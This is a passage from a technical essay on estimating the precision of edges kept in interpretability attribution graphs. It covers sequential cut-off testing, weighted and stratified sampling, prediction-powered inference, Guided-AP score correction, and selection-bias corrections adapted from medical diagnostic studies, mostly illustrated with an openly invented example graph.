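             that belong to this candidate
    check every edge in the sample that is still unchecked
    if any edge in the sample is refuted:
        stop
    result = this candidate

return result
```

The single random order lets the researcher reuse results. For each candidate, the first $n$ of its edges in that order are a simple random sample of its retained edges. The samples overlap, but testing candidates in a fixed order doesn't require independent samples.

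Suppose all 23 edges sampled from the top 100 pass. The sample for the top 200 has 26 edges, of which 14 are in the top 100 and already have results. The researcher checks the other 12, and they all pass. The sample for the top 400 has 27 edges, including 14 new ones. Three of these fail, so the procedure stops and returns the top 200 after 49 checks. Because this graph is invented, we know the true precision is 95%.

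The researcher can also add the 11 confirmed edges from below the cut-off, as SUPG does with the positive records in its sample. The graph then has 211 edges, of which 201 are real. Adding confirmed edges or removing refuted ones never lowers precision.

This run was luckier than most. Over repeated samples from the example graph, the fixed order and the divided error probability give these results:

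| Returned cut-off | Fixed order | Error divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 50% |
| Top 100 | 40% | 37% |
| Top 200 | 19% | 13% |
| Top 400 or looser | under 1% | under 1% |

The fixed order finds a good cut-off more often and with fewer checks. It takes about 33 checks on average and about 64 if it tests every candidate, while dividing the error probability takes about 90 to test all four. Both methods return a bad cut-off much less than 5% of the time here because the precision of the top 400 is well below the target. Their error rates would be closer to the permitted maximum if a candidate's precision were just under 90%.

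The most common outcome is no cut-off, and the researcher can't tell from it why the procedure failed. In the example graph, this happens 41% of the time even though two of the candidates meet the target. With ranking B, which has the same rank correlation but a precision of only 78% in the top 100, the procedure correctly returns no cut-off more than 99% of the time.

The researcher should finish the planned sample for the first candidate even after an edge fails. If 22 of the 23 edges pass, the researcher can report with 95% confidence that the precision of the top 100 is at least about 81%. This fallback claim doesn't raise the overall error probability. If the top 100 meets the 90% target, a lower limit below 90% is correct. If it doesn't, the limit and the test are wrong in the same unlucky samples.

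But the researcher can't draw a new random order and try again at 5%, because this gives a bad cut-off another chance to pass, as extending a sample does. A researcher who wants a second attempt has to plan for it before the first check and divide the error probability between the two attempts.

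## Which edges should be checked, and when is it better to check them all?

Sampling makes sense only if checking every retained edge would take too long. That time depends mainly on how many times the researcher has to run the network, and one run can sometimes check many edges.

### One run, many edges

Checking every edge is more practical in a graph of one prompt than across a whole model, because the graph contains only the features active on that prompt, and pruning typically leaves a few hundred of them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) rejects exact measurement because each feature needs its own run, but it considers every feature the researchers could search over, which is nearly 600,000 in a model with only 70 million parameters.

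The researcher may also need only one run per source, not one per edge. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) works this way in networks trained on gene activity in single cells:

1. Run the network normally and save its internal state after every layer.
2. Set one source feature to zero and work out how this changes the state at its layer.
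3. Run the later layers again from the changed state.
4. Translate the normal and the changed states into features, and record the difference for every later feature.

The procedure averages these differences over 200 cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) extends it to all 4,065 features that are active often enough at one layer, using 20 cells per feature. This took 17.7 hours on a single Apple M2 Max, or about 0.8 seconds per feature and cell. Repeating the normal runs each time, instead of saving them, would have taken about 20 days.

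Switching off a source once is enough to check all its edges if the check measures each target's own response. But attribution-patching scores predict a single edge's effect on the model's output. Switching off the source disturbs all its edges at once, so testing these scores takes a separate run for each edge.

Even separate runs can be fast. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched attention heads in Qwen3-8B and made 1,600 exact measurements in 14 seconds. At that speed, 2,000 edges would take about 18 seconds, so there is little reason to sample for an automated check on one short prompt in a model of this size. Sampling becomes useful when the model is much larger, when a person has to judge each result, or when each check averages over many prompts. Checking 30,000 edges on 200 prompts each would take about 15 hours at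 the same speed.

### When calibrating saves almost nothing

Suppose the top 200 edges of the example graph start from 40 sources, with five edges each. Checking all of them takes 40 runs, one per source. To test this cut-off at a 90% target, the researcher needs 26 random edges, which come from about 20 different sources on average. That halves the number of runs, but the test succeeds only 24% of the time. The plan with 100 checks succeeds 83% of the time, but its edges come from about 39 of the 40 sources, so checking every edge would take only about one more run.

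Checking every edge also gives a better result. The researcher knows the precision exactly and needs no confidence level, even though edges from one source tend to pass or fail together. They can then drop the 10 refuted edges and keep only the edges that passed.

Sampling saves more when every edge needs its own run, but not for small graphs. With a 90% target, the researcher needs 15 passes in a row for 30 retained edges and 12 for 20. A single refuted edge ends the attempt, so it is usually simpler to check the rest too. Sampling is worthwhile when the retained edges number in the hundreds or thousands and few of them share a run. The savings are even larger with human labels. In one of the examples from Kang and colleagues, labelling 1,000 images cost $80, while labelling all 50,000 would have cost $4,000.

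### Do false edges matter if someone checks them?

Kramár et al. (2024) argue in *AtP* that false positives are "typically not a big issue". They use attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect, then work down the ranking from the largest estimate, measuring each component exactly and discarding those with small effects. Important components that the estimates miss are harder to deal with, because finding them could mean measuring every component. A 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to measure on a 1,024-token prompt.

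This argument is good for someone who wants a short list of important components and will measure each one, but it fails when the researcher keeps unchecked edges. Of the top 400 edges in the example graph, 60 are false. If the researcher checks 40 at random and removes the failures, about six false edges will be removed and 54 will remain, which raises precision only from 85% to 86%. Reaching 90% by removal alone would take about 148 checks.

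False positives also slow down verification, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge, so a researcher with a fixed number of checks may run out before reaching some of the real effects. In the example graph, checking the top 40 edges would confirm about 40 of the 620 that would survive a check. If those are enough for the explanation the researcher has in mind, they don't need a precision estimate.

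### Uniform and stratified samples

The exact confidence limits assume a uniform sample, in which every retained edge has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the researcher instead divides the retained edges into score bands and draws a set number from each. If band $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the retained edges and has an observed pass rate $\hat p_h$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

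The estimate varies least when the number of checks in each band is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $W_h$ is the band's share of the edges and $p_h$ is its pass rate. Large bands and bands with mixed results therefore get more checks. For the top 400 edges, with pass rates of 98% for ranks 1–100, 92% for ranks 101–200 and 75% for the other 200, the best split of 40 checks is about 4, 9 and 27. This split has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for 40 uniform checks. Matching it with uniform checks would take about 50. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the researcher has to guess the pass rates before choosing the split.

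Confidence limits are a bigger problem. If 40 uniform checks all passed, the lower limit on precision would be about 93%. If the 40 banded checks all pass and the researcher calculates a separate limit for each band, dividing the 5% error probability among the three, the combined limit is only 68%, mostly because the first band gets only four checks. Better ways of combining bands exist, but the simplest solution is to make the number of checks in each band proportional to the band's size. The checks are then no more likely to all pass than under uniform sampling with the same precision, so the usual 29 passes are still enough for a 90% target. Proportional sampling guarantees that the sample covers the whole range of scores, though it doesn't make a good cut-off easier to accept.

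### Weighted samples and SUPG

A weighted sample gives each edge its own probability of selection. The researcher corrects for the unequal probabilities by dividing each label by its edge's probability. Suppose they check 80 of the top 400 edges and draw the lower 200 three times as often as the upper 200. In the sample, 19 of the 20 upper edges pass, as do 45 of the 60 lower edges. The raw pass rate is 80%, which is too low because the sample contains too many weak edges. Counting each upper label three times gives $(57+45)/(60+60)$, or 85%.

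Kang and colleagues worked out which probabilities are best for estimating the share of positives in a dataset. Suppose edge $i$ has a chance $a_i$ of passing, the researcher draws it with probability $w_i$, and there are $N$ edges. The variance of a single reweighted label is

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i}{N^2 w_i} - \bar a^2$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_i$. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and the sum is smallest when $w_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_i}$. An edge with an 81% chance of passing should therefore be three times as likely to enter the sample as one with a 9% chance, not nine times. Drawing in proportion to $a_i$ itself would rely too much on the scores, because a high chance of passing is still only a chance.

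Their system, SUPG, uses these square-root weights for 90% of the selection probability and spreads the other 10% evenly over all records to protect against bad scores. This even share ensures that no label counts more than ten times as much as it would in a uniform sample. Without it, a positive record with a score near zero would rarely be sampled, but its label would count enormously if it were. Kang and colleagues found that some such share is necessary to avoid catastrophic failures, but that its exact size matters little.

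For precision targets, SUPG also searches in two stages. It uses the first half of the labels to set an upper limit on the number of positives in the whole dataset. The example graph has 620 real edges, so no cut-off that keeps more than $620/0.9$, or 688 edges, can reach 90% precision. SUPG therefore draws the second half of the labels only from the part of the ranking where a cut-off could still meet the target. It splits the allowed error probability equally between the two stages.

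In tests with 1,000 to 10,000 labels, weighted sampling always beat uniform sampling of the whole dataset, and in one case it found 47 times as many positives. Its advantage was largest when positives were rare, and shrank as their share rose to 7%. It may help much less in attribution graphs, because 31% of the edges in the example graph are real and the first stage is weak when few edges are checked. If 9 of 30 uniformly sampled edges pass, the exact upper confidence limit on the share of real edges is 49%, or 988 edges, which rules out only cut-offs that keep more than about 1,100.

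The weights work best if each score is roughly the chance of passing, but an edge score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance, so the researcher would first have to convert scores into pass rates, perhaps using earlier graphs. Errors in this conversion make the weights less efficient but don't bias the estimate. More seriously, the Clopper–Pearson limit applies only to uniform samples. SUPG uses a normal approximation instead, which is unreliable for a few dozen checks.

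### Checks near the likely cut-off

Zeighami and colleagues criticise SUPG because its choice of what to label doesn't depend on the target. Even with square-root weights and the 10% reserve, only about 11 of 60 checks on the example graph would fall in the top 200. That is more than the six expected from uniform sampling, but far fewer than the 26 needed to justify keeping those edges.

A researcher who is still looking for a promising cut-off learns most by checking edges where the pass rate is changing. The table below compares two ways to allocate 30 exploratory checks.

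| Ranks | Share that would survive | Checks, uniform | Checks, focused | Expected passes, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 98% | 1.5 | 0 | – |
| 101–200 | 92% | 1.5 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 201–400 | 75% | 3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 401–800 | 45% | 6 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 801–2,000 | 8% | 18 | 0 | – |

The uniform sample uses 18 checks on edges that nobody would keep. The focused sample shows roughly where precision drops, which suggests trying the top 200 edges. A researcher who doubts the top-ranked edges should move a few checks to them, because with some scores precision dips among the highest values.

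The checks that certify the chosen cut-off should come from all retained edges. Testing only ranks 101–200 requires assuming that the stronger edges are at least as good, meaning that the pass rate never falls as the score rises. It also makes success less likely. All 23 edges checked from that band, which has a pass rate of 92%, would need to pass. This happens 11% of the time, compared with 24% for 26 edges drawn from the whole top 200.

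### Using the scores of unchecked edges

Every unchecked edge still has a score, and prediction-powered inference uses these scores to make an estimate more precise. The researcher first turns each score into a predicted chance of passing, $f$. In the notation of *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_U + (\bar Y_L - \bar f_L)$$

where $\bar f_U$ is the average prediction for unchecked edges, $\bar f_L$ the average prediction for checked edges, and $\bar Y_L$ the observed pass rate. Suppose 36 of 40 checks pass, and the average prediction is 92% for the checked edges but 88% for the others. The predictions were two points too high for the checked edges, so the estimate is 88 − 2, or 86%. The raw pass rate of 90% was too optimistic because the sample happened to contain stronger edges than average.

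A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_L + \lambda(\bar f_U - \bar f_L)$$

As *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) explains, $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the predictions. With the best $\lambda$ and many unchecked edges, the number of edges that must be checked for a given accuracy is about $1-\rho^2$ times the number needed without predictions, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the results of the checks.

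That correlation is usually low for precision, because the cut-off already uses most of the information in the scores. The figures below assume that the researcher knows the true pass rate of each band in the example graph and uses it as the prediction.

| Edges | Correlation | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.67 | 44% |
| Top 400 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Top 200 | 0.14 | 2% |

So the method would help a lot with estimating the base rate but hardly at all with estimating the precision of a good cut-off. It can make the estimate worse, since the researcher has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on using the labels alone only if the correlation is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. With 30 labels that is 0.19, and the correlation among the top 200 edges is lower. Pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed,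 so this threshold is only a rough guide.

The usual intervals also rely on a normal approximation. If every check passes, the labels don't correlate with the predictions, so PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to zero and gives a standard error of zero. For a few dozen checks, the exact limit from a uniform sample is better.

### Guided-AP: using checks to repair the scores

Checks can also improve the scores. Guided-AP, a method Zhang, Zheng and Wang published in October 2026, measures a few components exactly to find the errors in their attribution-patching estimates. On a given prompt, many components' estimates are off in the same direction, so the method can use these errors to correct the estimates for unmeasured components.

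For a single prompt, the method works as follows, with a budget of 256 measurements per layer:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight from each. These 64 are the pilot sample.
3. Measure the pilot components exactly and subtract their estimates from the results to get their errors.
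4. Add the median of these errors to every unmeasured estimate.
5. Spend the other 192 measurements on the components with the largest estimates, and replace those estimates with the exact values.

Using the median matters because a few errors are very large. If five pilot errors are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 2.0 (invented figures), the median is −0.1 but the mean is 0.3, and correcting by the mean would move most estimates the wrong way. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested.

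On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on measuring the largest estimates and correcting nothing. The three tasks were choosing the right name, completing facts, and making verbs agree with their subjects. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. A pilot of 32 was almost as good as one of 64.

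The pilot has to be representative. The errors of the components with the largest estimates poorly predicted those of the rest, so when the researchers took the median error from these components, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it on two of the Gemma tasks.

The second version uses many prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each attention head's average error, and added it to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average estimates by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. Using the 1,600 measurements directly to estimate the average effects would have been 6 to 15 times worse.

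These large gains appeared only for factual completion. There was no clear improvement on verb agreement, and on the name task the correction made the averages 52% worse in one of the two models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to biased labels. They had measured heads on the prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and errors on those prompts can differ from errors on others. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Learning the correction also takes time, so where it helped, it saved time overall only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter projects, measuring more components directly was better.

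### Better scores still need a separate test

Guided-AP reduces the average error in estimated effects, but that doesn't necessarily raise precision. The single-prompt version shifts all unmeasured estimates by the same amount. Estimates that are positive before and after the shift stay in the same order, so a cut-off that keeps a fixed number of them would keep the same ones. The error can therefore shrink a lot while the ranking barely improves. Zhang and colleagues also tested heads and neurons, not edges, and left sparse features to future work.

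More accurate scores could still give a better ranking, but the researcher can't measure the new ranking's precision with the same checks that produced it. Suppose they check 40 of the top 400 edges in the example graph and six fail. They then refit the scores, which pushes exactly those six below the cut-off and changes nothing else. The cut-off now keeps 394 edges, of which 340 are real, so the true precision is 86%. But all 34 remaining checked edges have passed, and 27 passes in a row would normally be enough to justify a 90% target for 400 edges, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the new ranking meets that target.

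The refit matched the known failures but gave no information about the unchecked edges. A separate confirmation sample avoids this problem if the researcher finishes refitting before drawing it. With 50 checks in total and a cut-off that keeps 200 edges, this leaves 24 checks for improving the scores and 26 for one attempt at certification. If checks from earlier graphs exist, using them for the refit is better because it leaves all 50 for the test.

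### What lies below the cut-off

None of these samples shows whether the cut-off has dropped an important edge. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses large effects. One is saturation. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change, so its gradient is almost zero even if a larger change would have a big effect. The other is cancellation, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, so a small error in one of them can make the estimate far too small.

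Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly before applying the linear approximation. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. For edges, they recommend leaving out this step, because it takes a lot of computing and estimating edges separately already reveals most cancellations.

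Since AtP\* can still miss things, they added a diagnostic that limits how large a missed effect could be:

1. Choose random subsets of components, with each component having a small chance of inclusion, such as 1%.
2. Patch all the components in a subset at once and measure the change in the output.
3. For each component below the cut-off, compare the average change for subsets that include it with the average for subsets that don't. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, its estimated effect is 0.2.
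4. Find the smallest effect size $\theta$ for which a statistical test can rule out, for every one of these components, an effect of $\theta$ or more.

One run provides evidence about every component, so the researcher doesn't have to measure them one at a time. The confidence level also needs no correction for the number of components, because the procedure can miss a component with an effect above $\theta$ only if the test for that component goes wrong.

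The diagnostic assumes that the effects of components roughly add up when patched together, and the test assumes approximately normal data. Kramár and colleagues tried it on attention components and neurons in models with up to 12 billion parameters, so its performance on edges is unknown. The diagnostic also puts an upper bound on the size of each missed effect but doesn't count them. For the top 200 edges of the example graph, it might show that no omitted edge changes the output by more than 0.05, even though the cut-off has dropped 430 edges that would pass a check.

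## What goes wrong when the checked edges are the easy ones?

A confidence limit on precision assumes that the researcher drew the checked edges at random. A researcher who has explored a graph for a while usually has a few dozen checked edges already, but these aren't a random sample, because people explore the parts of a graph they can understand. Those edges may pass more often than the rest. If so, using them as the validated set overstates precision, and checking more edges of the same kind doesn't help.

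### How easy edges get into a validated set

Researchers tend to test edges between features they can name. Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest features to label are those that respond to particular words, common in early layers, and those that promote particular words, common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. A set of clearly labelled edges will therefore contain too few edges from the middle of the network.

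It is also natural to test edges with large weights or short paths, because their effects should be easy to see. These edges are probably also more likely to pass, which for short paths fits the earlier finding that errors compound over layers.

The choice of prompt also matters. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku on prompts such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They fixed the feature labels before running any interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But they mostly ran those interventions after picking the cases, so the results come from prompts where the graph already made sense.

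Researchers often test several similar features as a group, which can hide false edges. In an invented example, five features are each predicted to raise a target by 0.2, but only three do and the other two have no effect. Switching off all five lowers the target by 0.6, more than half the predicted 1.0, so the group passes. Counting this as five confirmed edges would add two false ones to the validated set.

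Finally, people may report a check only when the edge passes. If they reported every pass but only half of the failures, edges with a true precision of 85% would have a reported pass rate of 92%. A record with no failures requires different methods.

The bias can also go the other way. If a researcher looks for mistakes in a graph by testing the edges that look wrong, the pass rate will be too low. That error is safer, but it can lead the researcher to reject a good cut-off.

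### A test that accepts the wrong cut-off

Suppose 160 of the top 400 edges in the example graph are readable, meaning the researcher can say what the features at both ends respond to. Of these, 152 (95%) would pass a check, compared with only 188 (78%) of the other 240. Precision for all 400 is 85%, below a 90% target.

The table shows how often two of the earlier test plans would accept this cut-off anyway, assuming independent draws.

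| Edges in the sample | Expected pass rate | 29 checks, no failures | 61 checks, at most 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable edges only | 95% | 23% | 41% |
| All 400 edges | 85% | 1% | 0.3% |

When only readable edges are checked, both plans far exceed the permitted 5%, and the larger one does worse. Extra checks reduce the random error, so they show more reliably that the readable edges meet the target, but the researcher wanted to know whether all the edges kept by the cut-off meet it.

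The researcher couldn't detect the problem from the results. After 29 passes in a row, they can correctly claim at 95% confidence that at least 90% of the readable edges are real, but they would be wrong to extend that claim to 240 edges that could never have been sampled.

### What happened when one study traced every feature

The gap between 95% and 78% is invented, and apparently nobody has measured such a gap in a real attribution graph. The closest evidence comes from the two single-cell studies that switched off one feature at a time, both of which used a transformer called Geneformer. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Ihor Kendiukhov chose the 30 source features at each of four layers that best matched known biology in public databases. Kendiukhov counted an edge if the later feature changed by more than half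 a standard deviation on average, and in the same direction in over 70% of cells.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov included 4,065 features from layer 5, whether or not they were annotated. They had 1,393,850 edges, or 343 per feature. The paper compares this with 1,737 edges per feature for 30 annotated features, which makes annotated features look five times as well connected.

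This comparison is wrong. The 1,737 comes from dividing 52,116 edges by 30, but the earlier paper attributes those edges to all 120 features at the four layers. Its average for the 30 features at layer 5 is 1,389. (Even that figure is uncertain, because the paper's totals for the four layers add up to about 165,000 edges, not 52,116.)

The experiments also differed in design: the first used 200 cells and measured effects in all 12 later layers, while the second used 20 cells and measured three layers. Comparing the same layers removes most of the gap. At layer 6, the annotated features averaged 191 edges and all features together averaged 171. At layer 17, the averages were 62 and 63. The number of cells could still matter. Kendiukhov suggests that 20 cells may be too few to detect small effects, but noisier estimates can also cross a fixed threshold by chance, so it isn't clear whether using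 fewer cells raises or lowers the edge count.

Of the 20 best-connected features at layer 5, eight had no annotation, including the third-ranked one with 1,951 edges. A validated set limited to annotated sources would leave out all 12,377 of these eight features' edges. In this model, how well connected a feature is seems to have little to do with whether it is annotated. Across all 4,065 features, 46% had no annotation, so a random 20 would include about nine without one.

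Familiar inputs made a bigger difference. The earlier paper also tested 90 features on two kinds of cells. Each feature at layer 0 had 236 edges to layer 5 on the leukaemia cell line that Kendiukhov had used when choosing well-annotated features, but only 75 on cells from healthy tissues. A researcher who tests features only on the kind of input that made them easy to label could get a similarly flattering result.

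*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports a larger mismatch between labels and importance, this time across the layers of a model that forecasts time series. Only 25.8% of the features in a middle layer had labels, but switching off 64 of that layer's features raised the forecast error from 2.61 to 25.32. In the final encoder layer, 59.8% had labels, and switching off features lowered the error from 3.62 to 2.73. A researcher who tested only labelled features would learn too little about the layer that the forecasts depend on most.

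None of these experiments compared edge scores with the results of checks. They are good evidence that choosing edges by label changes which ones get tested, but we can't use them to estimate how much it raises the pass rate.

### Random draws from a fixed list

The best remedy is to shuffle all the retained edges without looking at their labels, then check them in that order without skipping any. The researcher can still use earlier exploration to choose the cut-off, as long as the shuffle comes afterwards.

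An unreadable edge may be hard to explain, but it is often no harder to test than any other. The check specified earlier compares a measured change with a predicted one, and neither number depends on a label. Labels are needed only when passing depends on meaning, for example when a person has to judge whether the model has switched from one state's capital to another's.

The sample stops being random if the researcher skips an edge they can't read and takes the next one. In the example, all the checks would again come from the 160 readable edges. If an edge can't be checked, the researcher can count it as refuted. The lower limit on precision then stays valid, although it may be too low. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients don't get a definitive test. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues,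 2016) discusses how to prepare for this before a study begins.

### Corrections from medical testing

Sometimes a researcher has only the biased checks, perhaps because they come from an earlier project. Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem, which they call partial verification bias. Doctors may give everyone a quick test but confirm the result mainly in patients who look ill. For instance, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a blood test for prostate cancer after which men are advised to have a biopsy only if their result is above a threshold. Little is then known about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

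The bias is common and easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had it. In another review of 145 studies, 26% had it without their authors noticing.

de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain which measures it affects. It always distorts estimates of sensitivity, which here means the share of ill patients with a positive test and corresponds to recall. The medical counterpart of precision is the share of patients with a positive test who are really ill. Its estimate stays unbiased if the decision to confirm depends only on the test result, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient.

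Choosing which edges to check by score alone can still bias the precision estimate, because retained edges have different scores. A researcher who checks only the top 40 edges will overestimate precision for the top 400. If they have checked some edges in every score band, they can correct for this by weighting the bands. But if they chose readable edges, and those are equally common at every score, weighting by score leaves the estimate at 95%.

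Begg and Greenes published the classic correction in 1983. Applied to edges, it works as follows:

1. Divide the retained edges into groups according to whatever influenced which ones got checked.
2. Calculate the pass rate of the checked edges in each group.
3. Assume that the unchecked edges in the group would pass at the same rate.
4. Add up the expected passes and divide by the number of retained edges.

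Suppose a researcher checks 40 readable edges, of which 38 pass, and 10 others, of which 8 pass. The raw pass rate is 46 out of 50, or 92%. The correction applies each group's pass rate to the whole group, which gives 152 passing edges among the 160 readable ones (95%) and 192 among the other 240 (80%). Estimated precision is therefore 344 out of 400, or 86%.

Reweighting the checked edges, as for a deliberately weighted sample, gives the same answer. Each readable edge had a 1 in 4 chance of being checked and each of the others a 1 in 24 chance, so the total is $38\times4 + 8\times24 = 344$. But here the researcher didn't set the chances and has to estimate them from the edges that happened to get checked.

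When there are many traits to account for, simple groups become too small, and de Groot and colleagues describe multiple imputation as an alternative. For edges, the researcher would predict each missing result from everything known about the edge, such as its score, its layers and the quality of its labels. The researcher would fill in the missing results several times and combine the answers, so that the estimate reflects the uncertainty of the predictions.

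All these corrections assume that, among edges with similar recorded traits, the choice of which to check was unrelated to whether they would pass. If the researcher tested those ten unreadable edges because something about them looked promising, both the 80% and the corrected precision are too high. De Groot and colleagues point out that this can't be detected from the checked edges. It helps to record why each edge was chosen, since the researcher can correct only for recorded reasons.

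The corrections are also imprecise. One more failure among the ten unreadable edges would lower the estimate by six percentage points, and the 50 checks give only about as much precision as 20 random ones. Similarly, Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, note that an earlier method that resamples patients using such weights had little bias but larger standard errors than other corrections.

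Different methods can also give very different estimates from the same data. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied several methods for handling unclear results and missing confirmations to data from a breast cancer test, and one measure of the test's accuracy ranged from 16 to 603 depending on the method. A researcher can treat a corrected estimate from a few dozen edges as a warning that a cut-off is too loose, but it's weak evidence that the cut-off meets the target.

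### Edges that could never be checked

Reweighting fails completely for edges that had no chance of being checked. If $N$ is the number of retained edges, $\pi_i$ is the chance that edge $i$ gets checked, and $y_i$ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, the reweighted estimate of precision is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

An edge with a 1 in 24 chance of being sampled appears in one sample out of 24 on average and is counted 24 times when it does, so over many samples it contributes the right amount. Weighting can't correct for an edge that has no chance of being sampled, because that edge never appears.

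If nobody can check the 240 unreadable edges, the formula gives 152/400 on average, or 38%, because it treats all 240 as false. Dividing by the 160 checkable edges instead gives 95%, which assumes the other 240 are correct equally often. The checks can't show which estimate is closer to the true precision.

This happens in medicine when doctors have nothing to sample. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy a spot that lights up, but if nothing lights up, they don't know where to biopsy. In attribution graphs, an edge may be uncheckable because the only available check passes by construction, or because an outside researcher has a published graph but no access to the model.

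It is still possible to calculate the best and worst cases. If a share $c$ of the retained edges is checkable and has precision $p_c$, overall precision $p$ satisfies

$$c\,p_c \;\le\; p \;\le\; c\,p_c + (1-c)$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.4 and $p_c$ is 0.95, so precision is between 38% and 98%. The 60-point gap equals the share of uncheckable edges, and further checks can't narrow it. These bounds assume that the researcher knows $p_c$ exactly. If they have checked only 29 edges and all passed, the lower limit on precision is about 90% for checkable edges and falls to 36% for all retained edges.

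If all the checkable edges in the retained set are real, this method guarantees 90% precision only when at most 10% of the set is uncheckable. If 95% of the checkable edges are real, the limit is about 5%.

A researcher who can't meet that condition can still calculate what share of the uncheckable edges would have to be real. For all 400 edges to reach 90% precision, 360 would have to be real, including at least 208 of the 240 uncheckable ones (87%). Readers can then judge whether that is plausible. Alternatively, the researcher can limit the claim to the checkable edges.

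### Checking a few hard edges

Often the hard edges can be checked, but nobody has tried. The researcher can then test for the bias by checking a small random sample of them and comparing their pass rate with that of the easy edges. In the example, a random sample of ten unreadable edges would include at least one failure about 92% of the time, compared with about 41% if unreadable edges were as good as readable ones.

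With so few checks, a gap can easily look like chance. Suppose 38 of 40 readable edges pass, compared with 16 of 20 unreadable ones. If readability made no difference, at least four of the six failures would fall among the 20 unreadable edges about 9% of the time. The result isn't significant at the usual 5% level, even though the true gap in the example is 17 points. So finding no significant difference is poor evidence that an existing validated set is unbiased.

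The precision estimate depends on using the same check for easy and hard edges. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and those who tested negative a follow-up phone call. However, 181 patients who tested negative also got an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the estimated share of negative patients who had no fracture fell below the desired 97%. The test had looked more accurate when judged by phone calls than by X-rays. A lenient check could likewise make hard edges look better than a stricter check would.

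If the hard edges turn out to be worse, the researcher could drop them and keep only the readable ones. In the example, this raises precision to 95% but leaves 152 real edges. Tightening the cut-off to the top 200 gives the same precision and keeps 190 of them.

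## What can be estimated when only confirmed edges are on record?

The corrections for biased checking need some refuted edges, and many records contain none. A published circuit lists only the edges that researchers consider part of it, and their notes may describe only the interventions that worked. In such a record, every edge appears either confirmed or unchecked, but some that appear unchecked may have failed a check that nobody wrote down.

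When some positives are labeled and everything else is unknown, statisticians call the data positive-unlabeled. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed. But a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes.

### Unchecked edges are not false edges

The simplest way to handle unchecked edges is to count them all as false. Bekker and Davis say people often do this even though the assumption obviously doesn't hold. Circuit researchers do much the same when they score an algorithm against a published circuit and count any edge outside it as an error, as Conmy and colleagues did. But as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) points out, there is no definitive way to verify that a circuit is complete. An edge can also pass an intervention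 check and still be missing from the circuit because it doesn't matter for the task.

Counting unlisted edges as false is reasonable when the true circuit is known in advance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tests its edge scores on semi-synthetic models whose true circuits are known, and limits its conclusions to those models.

Suppose a record lists 62 confirmed edges from the example graph, 34 of them in the top 400. Counting the other 366 retained edges as false gives a precision of 34/400, or 8.5%, when the true precision is 85%. The 8.5% mostly reflects how much checking someone has done, so doubling the length of the record would roughly double the figure.

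### From recall to precision

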